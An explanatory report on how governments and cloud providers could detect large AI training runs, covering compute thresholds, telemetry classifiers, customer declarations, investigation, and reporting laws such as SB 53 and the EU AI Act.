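# Detecting large AI training runs by combining compute thresholds, classifiers, customer declarations and investigation

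## What has to be detected, who can see it, and the two ways to err

A government that bans or limits large AI training runs needs a way to detect them. A training run is the computation that sets or changes a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Inference is running a trained model to produce outputs. Both use the same chips, often in the same building and under the same contract. Most detection proposals therefore give a role to compute providers, the companies that make AI chips available to others or to their own developers, usually as a cloud service.

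Suppose a customer rents 4,000 Nvidia H100s, a common data-centre chip for AI, for three months and tells the provider that they will serve a chatbot. The provider does not normally read its customers' code or data, so it cannot check this directly. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) reviews the information that providers already collect. Billing records show which hardware the customer has and for how many hours. Monitoring systems record power use and the traffic between machines, and some providers also log how busy each chip's cores and memory are. These routine readings are called telemetry.

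A chatbot's load should rise and fall with its users, and its servers should exchange data with the internet all day. Large-scale training keeps the chips almost uniformly busy for weeks, with heavy, regular traffic between machines and little to or from the internet. If the 4,000 chips are as busy at 4 a.m. as at noon and exchange little data with the internet, the provider has grounds for doubt but not proof, because a company using a finished model to process a large backlog of documents would also produce a steady load.

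### One training step

Language models learn from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A training step starts with a forward pass, in which the model reads a batch of tokens and predicts the next token at each position. Inference consists only of forward passes. In training, the software then compares the predictions with the real text and computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions were. The backward pass goes back through the model's layers and calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Finally, the update shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

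The size of all this is counted in operations (FLOP), single arithmetic steps on a chip. In the forward pass each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. The backward pass needs two matrix multiplications for every one in the forward pass. One yields the derivatives for the layer's own weights, and the other yields the derivatives that the preceding layer needs for its calculation. That adds four operations per weight per token. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook, derives the usual rule of thumb from this:

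training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Inference on the same tokens takes 2 × weights × tokens operations, a third as many as training. The rule leaves out the weight update, which adds little because it happens only once per batch. Training a model with one trillion weights on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^26 operations.

The factor of three is of limited use to a provider because it applies per token, and the provider does not see tokens. A chatbot that handles three times as much text as a training run does the same amount of arithmetic.

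Memory use is another sign of training, because the backward pass reuses intermediate results from the forward pass. For a batch of four million tokens in a 64-layer model, How To Scale Your Model puts the full set of these results at roughly 84 terabytes, more than the combined memory of a thousand H100s. In practice, developers save some of them and recompute the rest. The most direct sign of training would be the weights changing in memory. Heim and colleagues think this sign is difficult to hide but that providers cannot currently observe it, so classifiers have to rely on indirect signs.

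Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from inference. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes it as the second stage of training, in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. The model makes many attempts at a task, called rollouts, and the scores they earn guide the weight updates. Producing a rollout takes only forward passes, so *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), which proposes that AI companies disclose how they divide their computing power, counts rollouts as internal inference. A chip that only generates rollouts may look much like one that serves customers, even though its output feeds a training run. Any rule on training has to specify whether generating rollouts counts as training.

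### From operations to chips and days

The 10^26 operations threshold recurs throughout this field, partly because a US executive order used it as a reporting threshold from 2023 to 2025. It can be translated into hardware using a formula from the research group EleutherAI's guide to training compute, in which total operations equal the number of chips times the speed each chip actually reaches times the duration.

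An H100 has a published speed of roughly 10^15 operations a second. Real training runs reach only part of that, since chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. At 34 per cent of the published speed, one chip performs 3.4 × 10^14 operations a second. Over ninety days, or about 7.8 million seconds, it completes about 2.6 × 10^21 operations. A training run of 10^26 operations would therefore need about 38,000 chips to finish in ninety days.

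Heim and colleagues put the number at around 60,000 H100s, also assuming 90 days and 34 per cent utilisation. That doesn't match the H100's published speed, because it would require a chip with a peak of about 6.3 × 10^14 operations a second, or utilisation nearer 21 per cent. Their general point still holds, because few customers rent either number of chips. But a provider that only examined customers with 60,000 chips or more would miss a run that needs 38,000.

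A training run can use fewer chips if it lasts longer. About 9,300 H100s would reach 10^26 operations in a year, and about 113,000 would do it in a month. A single H100 would need about 9,300 years, which is why large runs are spread over so many chips. Spreading the work creates traffic between chips that providers can see. Typically, groups of chips process different parts of each batch and must pool their results before every update to keep their copies of the weights identical. Large models also do not fit on one chip, so chips that hold different parts of the model pass intermediate results back and forth within each step. A chatbot service, by contrast, can run as many separate copies of a model, each on a small group of chips, and the copies do not need to be synchronized.

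The customer with 4,000 H100s could perform about 10^25 operations in three months but would need more than two years to reach 10^26. If the rule starts at 10^26, the provider can clear this rental from billing records alone, provided the customer has no chips elsewhere. If the rule starts at 10^25, the provider has to investigate further.

Anthropic has recommended the lower threshold, 10^25 operations, since June. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December that most of the Claude models the company released this year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power, since dangerous models may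 come from clusters too small for anyone to monitor. Lowering the threshold partly addresses that worry but requires checking many more customers.

### Four layers of checking

Four kinds of check can work together here, and the chatbot customer would meet them roughly as follows.

- A compute threshold is a number of operations, or a speed, above which a legal duty or a check applies. The provider can compare it with the customer's chips and hours, and most customers drop out at this point.
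- A declaration is a statement by a customer or operator of what work the chips will do or have done. Here it reads "serving a chatbot".
- Workload classification decides from telemetry what kind of work the chips are doing, such as training, inference or non-AI computing, without reading code or data.
- Investigation deals with the doubtful cases. Passing a case from an automatic check to a closer one, and eventually to a person, is called escalation. An investigator could ask to see the chatbot and evidence that it has users.

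A declaration alone does little against someone who is prepared to lie, but it gives the classifier a specific claim to test. Checking whether a workload looks like a chatbot is easier than working out what it is with no starting claim, and a false declaration can itself be an offence. Heim and colleagues combine these elements in a screening process for cloud customers. The technical parts are unfinished. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists both the classification and the verification of computing workloads as open problems.

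### False alarms and missed runs

Any such system can go wrong in two ways.

| | A check flags the case | No check flags the case |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited training | Detected run | Missed run |
| Permitted work | False alarm | Correctly left alone |

The detection rate is the share of prohibited cases that the checks flag. The false-alarm rate is the share of permitted cases that they flag. A classifier usually produces a score, and its operator picks a decision cut-off, the score above which the classifier raises an alarm. Lowering the cut-off catches more prohibited runs but also disturbs more lawful customers.

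Where to set the cut-off depends on whom each kind of error harms. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) expect a regulator searching for covert training to accept more false alarms in order to catch every run, while a provider would set the cut-off higher to spare legitimate customers. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high in commercial use, given the consequences of wrongly reporting a customer to a regulator. The problem is worse when the base rate, the share of screened cases that really are prohibited training, is low, because most alarms may then be false.

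Detection also depends on whether the rule requires developers to report training runs or bans them. Under a reporting duty, a developer can train lawfully by filing a report, so many will declare their runs and the checks mainly have to find the rest. If a run is missed, the government lacks information that it may still obtain later. Under a ban, filing a report doesn't make a prohibited run lawful, so everyone who starts one has a reason to hide it, and declarations will come mostly from people with nothing to hide or from people who are lying. Investigators also have to work quickly, because if an investigation takes six weeks, a 90-day run is almost half finished before anyone can stop it. False alarms do more harm under a ban, since the response may be to halt a lawful service instead of sending a letter.

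Until recently this was largely a discussion about reporting, but in 2026 people inside the leading AI companies began asking for ways to slow development. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that 1,134 employees of those companies signed a letter on 28 July asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development. The letter asked for the option to pause later rather than for an immediate pause. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and called for slower gains in capability, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls for Pause in AI Development, Sort Of* (McKay, 2026).

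Some pacing proposals would not rely on counting operations. Kaplan discusses one from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, under which laboratories would adopt common limits based partly on a model's loss, which power and network readings do not reveal. But an agreement that stops training while existing services continue does require someone to distinguish training from those services. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, argues that because the tools are not ready, a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. On that view, better detection would allow the data centres to reopen.

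### Who is hiding from whom

How far anyone can trust the readings depends on who controls the machines. Rahman and Tajdari distinguish two situations.

A cloud customer may try to hide training from its provider. The customer controls its own software, but the provider controls the hardware and the system software underneath. The customer can try to make its work look different, though it cannot alter the provider's billing or power records. Heim and colleagues also expect that changing a workload's power use or network traffic would make it substantially less efficient, which is expensive when a single run costs tens of millions of dollars. However, some customers rent bare machines and install all the software themselves, which makes it harder for the provider to collect readings from inside the machines, although the provider still controls the network.

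In the other situation, the operator, meaning whoever controls the data centre and its software, hides training from a regulator. The suspect now produces the telemetry, so a power reading is closer to another declaration than to the evidence a provider gets by measuring a customer's machines. Rahman and Tajdari state that their own method works against an operator only if the hardware guarantees that the operator cannot switch off or alter the chips' readings and cannot feed invented ones to the monitor. Ordinary software cannot give those guarantees. A backward pass takes about twice the operations of a forward pass whoever owns the chip, but a regulator can use that difference only if it can trust the measurements.

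Much of the most advanced work falls into this harder situation, because many leading developers run their own data centres or have close partnerships with the companies that do. Heim and colleagues point out that when developer and provider are in effect one firm, the two may have an incentive to collude, and they suggest whistleblower schemes or direct inspections by the regulator. A large cloud company can be in both positions at once, checking the customer with 4,000 chips while training its own models.

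## Screening cloud customers in four steps: the 2024 proposal

In early 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed that American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report those that trained very large models. The executive order behind the proposal also required AI developers to report their own large training runs, but it included no way to check those reports. Heim and colleagues suggested that compute providers could check them, and a short box in their paper outlines an example process. This process is the first full version of the layered approach, though they offer it as a contribution to a debate and not as a policy ready for use.

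The provider completes three of the four steps before screening any customers. It first lists the hardware it offers that could train a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time. It then records how known workloads behave on that hardware and, in the third step, uses the recordings to build a classifier. In the fourth step, the provider checks who its customers are, asks what they intend to do, tests their answers with the classifier and follows up the doubtful cases.

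Suppose the law bans unlicensed training runs above 10^26 operations, and an unlicensed company called Larkspur asks a provider for 40,000 H100s for ninety days, saying they will serve its chatbot. At 34 per cent of their published speed, the chips could perform about 1.06 × 10^26 operations in that time. Larkspur could therefore carry out a prohibited run, but only by using nearly all of that capacity to train one model.

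### Before the order arrives

The provider's list depends on the definition of efficient training, which Heim and colleagues define as training within set limits of cost and time. Providers tend to specialise in particular chips and server designs, so the list could be short. It would include Larkspur's 40,000 linked H100s. The time limit needs to be long enough to cover slower training runs. If the provider lists only clusters that can reach 10^26 operations within ninety days, it will overlook a customer willing to train more slowly with 9,300 H100s on a one-year contract.

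For the second step, the provider needs labelled data, meaning recordings of workloads whose type it already knows. It can run training, inference and scientific computing on each listed configuration and log the power use, network traffic and chip activity. This is expensive at Larkspur's scale, since one day of test training on 40,000 chips uses 960,000 chip-hours that the provider could have sold. The proposal therefore allows simulated workloads and suggests that providers with similar hardware build larger datasets together.

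In the third step, the provider uses the recordings to build a test for training runs. It can write simple rules by hand, for example that a cluster is probably training if its chips stay almost uniformly busy for a week with little internet traffic. It can also have a machine-learning classifier find the distinguishing patterns. One classifier may work for all the listed hardware, or each configuration may need its own.

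The provider also has to decide which categories the classifier should recognise. In 2024, Heim and colleagues thought providers could probably detect large-scale inference and large-scale pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large dataset. They put reinforcement learning in a separate category, enhancement, which they described as refining a trained model with a smaller dataset. Reinforcement learning rollouts look much like inference, so a classifier built around pre-training and inference could misclassify a substantial part of a modern training run.

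### Larkspur's order

The provider starts by checking Larkspur's identity. Banks call this check know-your-customer, and *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) adapts it for cloud computing. Under the scheme, Larkspur would have to provide proof of incorporation and name its directors and beneficial owners, meaning anyone who owns at least 25 per cent of the company or exercises substantial control over it. The provider would compare these details with government registries and ask whether Larkspur plans to sublet the chips. Unclear funding would count against a customer, as would a request for far more computing power than developers of leading models typically use.

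None of this should surprise a company spending tens of millions of dollars, because orders that large usually go through a sales team anyway. A well-funded customer that wants to hide its owners is harder to deal with. For such cases, Heim and colleagues point to banks, which sometimes commission intelligence reports on high-risk clients. Knowing who Larkspur is gives a regulator someone to hold responsible and can help the provider notice when several accounts belong to one developer, though it does not tell the provider what the chips will be used for.

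For customers who do not order everything at once, Egan and Heim recommend a running count of operations, with warnings at, for instance, 50 and 80 per cent of the compute threshold. If Larkspur had used its 40,000 chips without a contract for the full ninety days, it would have triggered the warnings after about 43 and 68 days and crossed the threshold after 85. A customer that reached the threshold without completing the identity checks would lose access. The running count would also flag the patient customer with 9,300 chips about six months before it reached the threshold.

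Larkspur then declares that the chips will run its chatbot. Egan and Heim concede that providers can find such statements hard to verify. One inexpensive check is to compare the declared use with the customer's line of business. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) rate this method as unintrusive but of low effectiveness. It would not help with Larkspur, because a company that sells a chatbot has good reason both to train models and to run them.

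The provider then runs its classifier. For the first two weeks, the readings rise and fall with the time of day, as expected for a chatbot. On day 15, the chips become almost uniformly busy and the internet traffic drops. The classifier's score for training rises slightly above the cut-off, which contradicts the declaration.

The proposal is least developed on what the provider should do at this point. The box calls for "follow-up analyses where useful", especially when the classifier's confidence is low, but does not describe them. Elsewhere, Heim and colleagues suggest a provider could ask the customer for a justification or evidence, as a bank does with a suspicious payment, and restrict the customer's computing power in the meantime. They also want providers to refer clear violations and some complex cases to the regulator.

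Suppose Larkspur replies that it has postponed its launch and is using the chips to train four smaller models, each below the legal limit. Its declaration is now out of date, but the training may be lawful. The provider could have learned of the change earlier by requiring a new declaration for every large workload, an option included in the box. The provider now has to establish how large the runs are, using data that Larkspur could not have falsified.

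### What the provider can see

Heim and colleagues sort a provider's data into five levels.

| Level | Examples | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, billing address, card details, internet addresses used | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Cluster | Power use, traffic between servers | Yes, to keep the service running | Only by changing the workload, probably at a cost in performance |
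| Node (a single server) | How busy the chips' cores and memory are | Some providers do | Only by changing the workload, probably at a cost in performance |
| Workload | Code, training data, settings | No, by design | Depends on the method of checking |

The billing data are the most secure but show only how much computing the customer bought, and the provider cannot access the code or training data. A classifier therefore has to rely mainly on data from the cluster and node levels. Larkspur cannot edit the provider's readings at these levels, but it can run its software differently so that the readings change. Heim and colleagues argue that such disguise would be too expensive because it would reduce efficiency, but they do not measure the losses they expect, so their argument remains a plausible estimate.

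One signal in the proposal, a chip's count of operations in each number format, can help separate AI from other work, because AI often uses less precise numbers than scientific computing does. The counts are much less useful for separating training from inference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judges numerical precision an unreliable guide to that distinction and notes that developers have trained large language models in a low-precision, 8-bit format.

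Confidential computing could eventually give providers some workload-level information. Chips such as the H100 have a protected area that hides code and data even from the provider. In principle, a customer could use it to prove a single fact, such as which dataset it trained on, without revealing anything else. Heim and colleagues considered the technique unproven in commercial use. Without such proofs, confidential computing makes the provider's task harder, because it hides data that the provider could otherwise inspect if the law required it.

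### How large is the run?

A classifier indicates what kind of work the chips are doing. Heim and colleagues propose a second technique, compute accounting, to find out how much of that work the chips have done. It has two versions.

The simpler version gives a theoretical budget. The provider applies the usual formula, chips times speed times duration, to its billing data and assumes a level of utilisation. For Larkspur's full ninety days, the result is 1.06 × 10^26 operations.

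The other version, a measured budget, replaces the assumption with readings from the hardware. The most direct readings come from counters in the chips, which record how many instructions each chip has carried out. If the provider cannot read those counters, it can estimate the total from how busy the cores were, how much data moved in and out of memory, or how much power the servers drew. Power is a rough guide because it does not rise in proportion to the work done. If Larkspur's chips had been idle for 30 of the 90 days and otherwise run at the assumed speed, the measured budget would be about 7 × 10^25 operations, and the provider could rule out a run above the limit on its own machines.

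The total number of operations a customer uses is useful even when the classifier fails completely, because no single run can use more than that total. If the total is below the limit, so is every run, however the customer divided its computing among large runs, small runs and other uses such as a chatbot.

The theoretical budget is a true upper bound only if the provider assumes that the chips ran at full speed. At that speed, about 13,000 H100s would reach 10^26 operations in ninety days, compared with 38,000 at 34 per cent of full speed, so the provider would look into many customers who could not reach the limit in practice. Assuming 34 per cent would miss a customer whose software was unusually efficient. Measured data would largely solve both problems.

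A total above the limit does not prove that any single run exceeded it. Egan and Heim point out that developers experiment and start again, so their total use can be two to four times what the final training run takes. A developer whose final run took a lawful 4 × 10^25 operations might therefore show a total of 1.6 × 10^26, and a provider that treated that total as a single run would raise a false alarm.

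The provider can narrow this down with network records, because servers that work on the same model exchange data. Larkspur's records show four groups of 10,000 chips, with heavy traffic inside each group and none between them. Even at full published speed, each group could perform only about 7.8 × 10^25 operations in ninety days. As far as this provider can tell, then, Larkspur's explanation holds, and no one has had to read its code. This reasoning depends on large runs needing a lot of communication. Training methods that need less traffic would weaken it, and Reuel and colleagues point to substantial research on training across distant clusters.

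Larkspur may also have chips elsewhere, and a customer that does only part of a run with each provider may never reach the limit with any of them. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record the rate of computing as well as the total. Avellar and Grunewald propose that auditors examine how much computing capacity providers have supplied to each customer. They describe this method as new and rate it as moderately effective.

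### The evidence in 2024

Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial compute providers, large and small, between October 2023 and February 2024. The interviews indicated that providers often already collect readings at the cluster and node levels and use them to understand and speed up customers' workloads. Google, Microsoft and Alibaba have published research on such data. This is reasonable evidence that the data exist, although six interviews cannot show how common the practice is. It is also harder to defend a reading that a customer disputes than to use one to speed up the customer's software.

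The paper relies mainly on experiments at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as evidence that classification works. Classifiers in those experiments reached 95 per cent accuracy, a figure that researchers in this field have long cited and that is easy to misread.

*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses data from a cluster with 448 Nvidia V100s, an older chip than the H100. The researchers ran 3,430 jobs with well-known neural networks for images, language and graphs, and labelled each job by hand. They recorded seven readings for every chip, including utilisation, memory use, temperature and power. The classifier had to identify which of 26 network variants a job used from one minute of these readings. The best method got 93 per cent right when the minute came from the middle of a job. No method did better than about 83 per cent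 on the first minute, possibly because software loads its data in much the same way whichever network it will train.

In *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022) improved on this by using each job's whole recording. They cut it into 100 or 1,000 windows and gave the classifier either the average or the standard deviation of each reading in every window. Accuracy rose to just over 95 per cent. However, they assigned each chip's recording to the training or test set separately, so recordings from the same job could end up in both sets. This probably made the test somewhat easier.

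All the labelled jobs were training jobs, so the classifier learned to tell one network from another and never had to separate training from inference. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often the classifier would mistake a busy chatbot for a training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) nonetheless reports the result as 95 per cent accuracy in identifying AI training, which the experiment does not support, and rates workload classification as ready for use where customers cooperate. The experiment does show that a handful of ordinary readings carry a lot of information about a workload, since picking one network out of 26 is in some respects harder than choosing between two categories.

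The improvement also has a drawback under a ban. A classifier that needs the whole recording can identify a job only after it has finished, but a regulator wants to stop a prohibited run while it is under way. Weiss and colleagues suggest early classification as a subject for further research.

Heim and colleagues raised several objections to their own evidence. In most of the studies they reviewed, the researchers produced the labelled data by running the workloads themselves, with more uniform software and datasets than real customers would use. The studies also covered few types and sizes of hardware. Larkspur's order was for about ninety times as many chips as the MIT cluster had.

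They were also worried about the remaining 5 per cent. In the MIT experiment an error meant naming the wrong network, so the figure is not a false-alarm rate for detecting training. But if a real classifier did have a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, a provider with 200 lawful customers on its list would wrongly flag about ten of them in each round of checks. If every alarm went straight to a regulator, those customers would have to defend themselves against an accusation of illegal training. The declaration and the follow-up are there partly to prevent this, by having the provider question the customer first, as Larkspur's did.

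A classifier would also go out of date, because the readings depend on the model's design, the training method and the chips, all of which change. Providers would therefore have to repeat the second and third steps regularly. Customers who want to hide what they are running would adapt too, and Heim and colleagues recommend that providers test their classifiers against deliberate attempts at disguise. A year later, Reuel and colleagues still listed resistance to such attempts as an unsolved problem. Rahman and Tajdari have since built a classifier specifically to detect training and tested it against operators who try to evade detection.

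### Privacy and ordinary customers

Cloud companies sell privacy as part of their service, and many customers would object to a provider that studied their work for a government. The 2024 US proposal drew this criticism because it applied identity checks to all foreign customers, whatever they rented. According to Heim and colleagues, critics called the rule ineffective against cyber threats, bad for privacy and harmful to American providers' competitiveness. More recently, *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites a think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, for the view that identity checks on cloud customers are incompatible with privacy rules.

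Heim and colleagues answer that their process would affect almost no customers. A small business that hosts a website or a student who rents one chip never reaches the fourth step, because neither uses hardware on the provider's list. Those who do reach it are mostly large companies, and European data protection law is generally less strict about information on companies than about information on individuals. The provider would also share its readings only if it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Egan and Heim add that most customers are likely to be far below the threshold and a few well above it, so there should be few borderline cases.

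This is a good answer for ordinary customers, but it is less reassuring for the companies on the list, whose trade secrets may be worth billions of dollars. The MIT results count against the proposal here, because if seven routine readings can reveal which of 26 networks a customer is training, they may also reveal something about the design of an unreleased model. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that some of this data could expose details of a customer's work, and want providers to state in their terms of service what they collect and how they use it. Competing providers would need to take similar care if they pooled labelled recordings from customers' jobs.

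Reporting across borders adds a legal problem, since European courts have twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. Heim and colleagues suggest that an American provider could report a customer in an allied country to that country's government, which could then share some of the information with the US government.

Small cloud providers may be unable to afford the test runs and compliance departments that large ones can. Heim and colleagues warn that regulation could strengthen the companies that already dominate the market, and they suggest that public agencies help develop standards and open-source tools.

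The number of customers the process affects depends on where the law sets its limit. If the limit were the 10^25 operations that Anthropic recommends, about 3,800 H100s could reach it in ninety days, so the provider's list would have to include clusters a tenth of the size.

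## Reporting laws built on compute thresholds and self-declaration

Legislators have mostly used compute thresholds and declarations, the two layers that take the least effort to apply. None of the measures below requires anyone to classify workloads, although two would have had cloud companies help find large training runs.

| Measure | Who reports or checks | Trigger | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
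| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | Developers and owners of large clusters | Training above 10^26 operations, or a cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second | President Trump rescinded it in January 2025 |
| US cloud rule (proposed January 2024) | US cloud providers, about foreign customers | A foreign customer trains a large model | Not final when Trump rescinded the order |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Developers and cluster operators | Training above 10^26 operations that costs over $100 million | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
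| US Commerce guidance (May 2025) | Chip exporters and cloud providers | Warning signs, with no compute threshold | Guidance, with no duty to report training |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Developers | Training above 10^25 operations | Duties on developers began in August 2025 |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Developers | Training above 10^26 operations | In force since January 2026 |

### The US order and the cloud rule

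Executive Order 14110 applied to developers once they showed an intention to build a very large model. They had to tell the government about planned or ongoing training, who held the model's weights, how the weights were protected, and how the model performed in tests designed to make it misbehave. Models trained mainly on biological sequence data had a lower reporting threshold of 10^23 operations. Owners of large clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The order defined a cluster as machines in a single data centre joined by a network faster than 100 gigabits a second (Federal Register, 2023).

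The government could have compared the two kinds of report and questioned any developer that owned an enormous cluster but declared no large training run. But a cluster report gave only the capacity of the machines, and a company also needs a lot of capacity to run a popular chatbot.

The two limits also let a developer carry out a reportable run on a cluster too small to report. At the H100's published speed, a cluster had to contain around 100,000 chips before its owner reported it, but a ninety-day run of 10^26 operations needs only about 38,000. For such a run, the government would have had nothing to compare with the developer's own statement. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule with quarterly reports, but had not completed it when the order ended.

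The order also led to the cloud rule that Commerce proposed in January 2024, which was aimed at foreign customers' models that could be used in cyberattacks. The order's text in the Federal Register also covered foreign companies that resell American cloud services. A reseller would have had to pass on reports of its own foreign customers' training runs or lose the right to resell.

A provider would have had to report such a run within fifteen days of knowing about it. The proposed rule counted awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a provider could not have avoided the duty by deliberately ignoring obvious signs. But it would not have had to search its telemetry for them. If a customer gave a plausible but false account of its work and the provider believed it, the provider would not have had to report the run.

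The cloud rule would have applied to Larkspur, the invented company that rented 40,000 H100s for a chatbot, only if the company were foreign, and even then the provider might not have had to report it. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the order covered only runs that exceeded 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second. Larkspur's chips could reach only about 4 × 10^19 operations a second, although they would have counted if they were part of a larger connected cluster in the same building.

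The order shows that a government can write a reporting duty for cloud providers and begin to collect information from developers. But the cloud rule never took effect, so providers never had to report foreign customers' training runs, and the order is not evidence that they can recognise one. Ansari therefore goes too far in arguing that the order showed reporting by cloud providers to be operationally feasible.

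In May 2025, Commerce issued guidance on the diversion of advanced chips to China and other restricted destinations. One warning sign it listed was a data centre that could not show it had enough power and cooling for the chips it had ordered. Commerce also warned that a cloud provider might need an export licence if it knew that a customer based in China would use the provider's chips to train models for weapons or military intelligence. This licence requirement again depends on what the provider knows, and it applies to certain customers and purposes whatever the size of the run.

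Export controls are otherwise a poor way to find out how rented chips are used. Ansari found that, as of April 2026, the controls alone neither let anyone verify how a buyer used a chip nor stopped a restricted company from getting similar computing power through the cloud.

### California's first attempt

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) came closest to having cloud providers collect a declaration from customers at sign-up. It would have required anyone operating a large cluster to have written procedures for customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model. Among other things, the operator would have had to assess whether a prospective customer intended to train one. Unlike the federal cloud rule, the bill would have applied to American customers too.

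The bill used the federal speed threshold for clusters but dropped the condition that all the machines be in one data centre. It also had a second trigger, the cost of training, which the developer was to assess using average cloud prices. At 34 per cent of the H100's published speed, 10^26 operations take about 82 million H100-hours. At any price below about $1.22 an hour, a run of that size would have cost less than $100 million and fallen outside the bill. As chips became cheaper, the bill would have covered only larger and larger runs.

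An operator assessing Larkspur would have had its identity, its order and its own account of what it was doing. The bill did not specify how to test a denial against power or network readings. Developers would have had to send the state's Attorney General a statement of compliance and hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. An auditor might well have found a false statement, but a company that denied training a covered model would have had no reason to hire one. In that case, the person most likely to expose the company was probably an employee, whom the bill protected from retaliation.

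Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting among other things that it focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53. A California State Assembly analysis describes SB 53 as narrower than the vetoed bill, with a light-touch approach based on transparency.

### The laws now in force

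The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a report when they release a new model and notify the state of serious safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The law does not require developers to declare a training run when it starts, or cloud companies to question their customers.

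The law is clearer than the federal order about what counts towards the total. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot stay below the limit by counting only pre-training. But the developer does the counting, and if it decides that a model took 9 × 10^25 operations, the model is outside the law and the state receives no figure to check.

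SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements, but only about catastrophic risk, how the developer manages it, and whether a large developer follows its published plan. A false operation count does not clearly fall into any of these categories. The law exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, which protects an honest miscalculation. Like SB 1047, it also protects employees who report violations. That may be the most useful provision for finding a hidden run, since large runs involve many people.

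According to the California State Assembly, legislators amended the bill to address opponents' objections. They removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue limit from $100 million to $500 million, and excluded models below the compute threshold. They also removed a provision letting the Attorney General make certain adjustments by regulation. The remaining check is an annual review by the California Department of Technology, which may recommend new definitions, according to National Law Review.

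New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the Californian approach as trusting companies to choose their safety practices and disclose the evidence, while giving public bodies the power to verify their claims. This is a sensible way to learn about the risks of models that companies acknowledge, but it gives regulators little help with models that companies conceal.

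The EU AI Act does require developers of general-purpose models to notify the European Commission, and its threshold of 10^25 operations is a tenth of California's. They must do so within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that they will reach it. Above the threshold, the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" and poses a systemic risk, which the developer must assess and reduce. The developer may argue that its model is an exception. Under the Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, the total includes computing used to generate synthetic training data as well as pre-training and fine-tuning.

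The Commission has stronger means of exposing a false declaration than California. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, act on alerts from a panel of independent scientists and, from August 2026, fine model developers that supply misleading information. These powers work best once a model is public, because outsiders can then ask why the Commission was never notified of such a capable model. The Act regulates models placed on the EU market, so a developer that keeps a model for its own use may not have to notify the Commission.

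Ansari compared the EU, the US and Britain, which relies on voluntary testing, and found that none had an independent technical way to verify a developer's operation count or to establish that it had disclosed every relevant run. The US order was no longer in force by then, but it had the same gap.

California may now try to close part of this gap. Recommendations published in November 2026 with the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) called for independent testing and verification at every stage of training, development and deployment. They also called for a state power to order emergency shutdowns and to cap AI systems' development of their own successors. These are proposals, and the state first needs qualified auditors. de Boer, in *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*, notes that the state's new registry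 of AI auditors need not be fully operating until January 2029.

The federal government has taken a different approach since June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that Executive Order 14409 directs agencies to assess how advanced models could be used in cyber operations. These assessments could reveal a dangerous capability in a model trained with little compute, but only after someone has trained the model and an agency knows about it.

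### Why legislators keep choosing a number of operations

A great advantage of a compute threshold is that developers can know before training whether the law applies to them. They have to plan their chips and training time in advance, so they can estimate the number of operations. A provider can make a rough check from the bills it sends customers. Capability tests can't show in advance whether the law applies, because there is nothing to test until at least part of the training is done.

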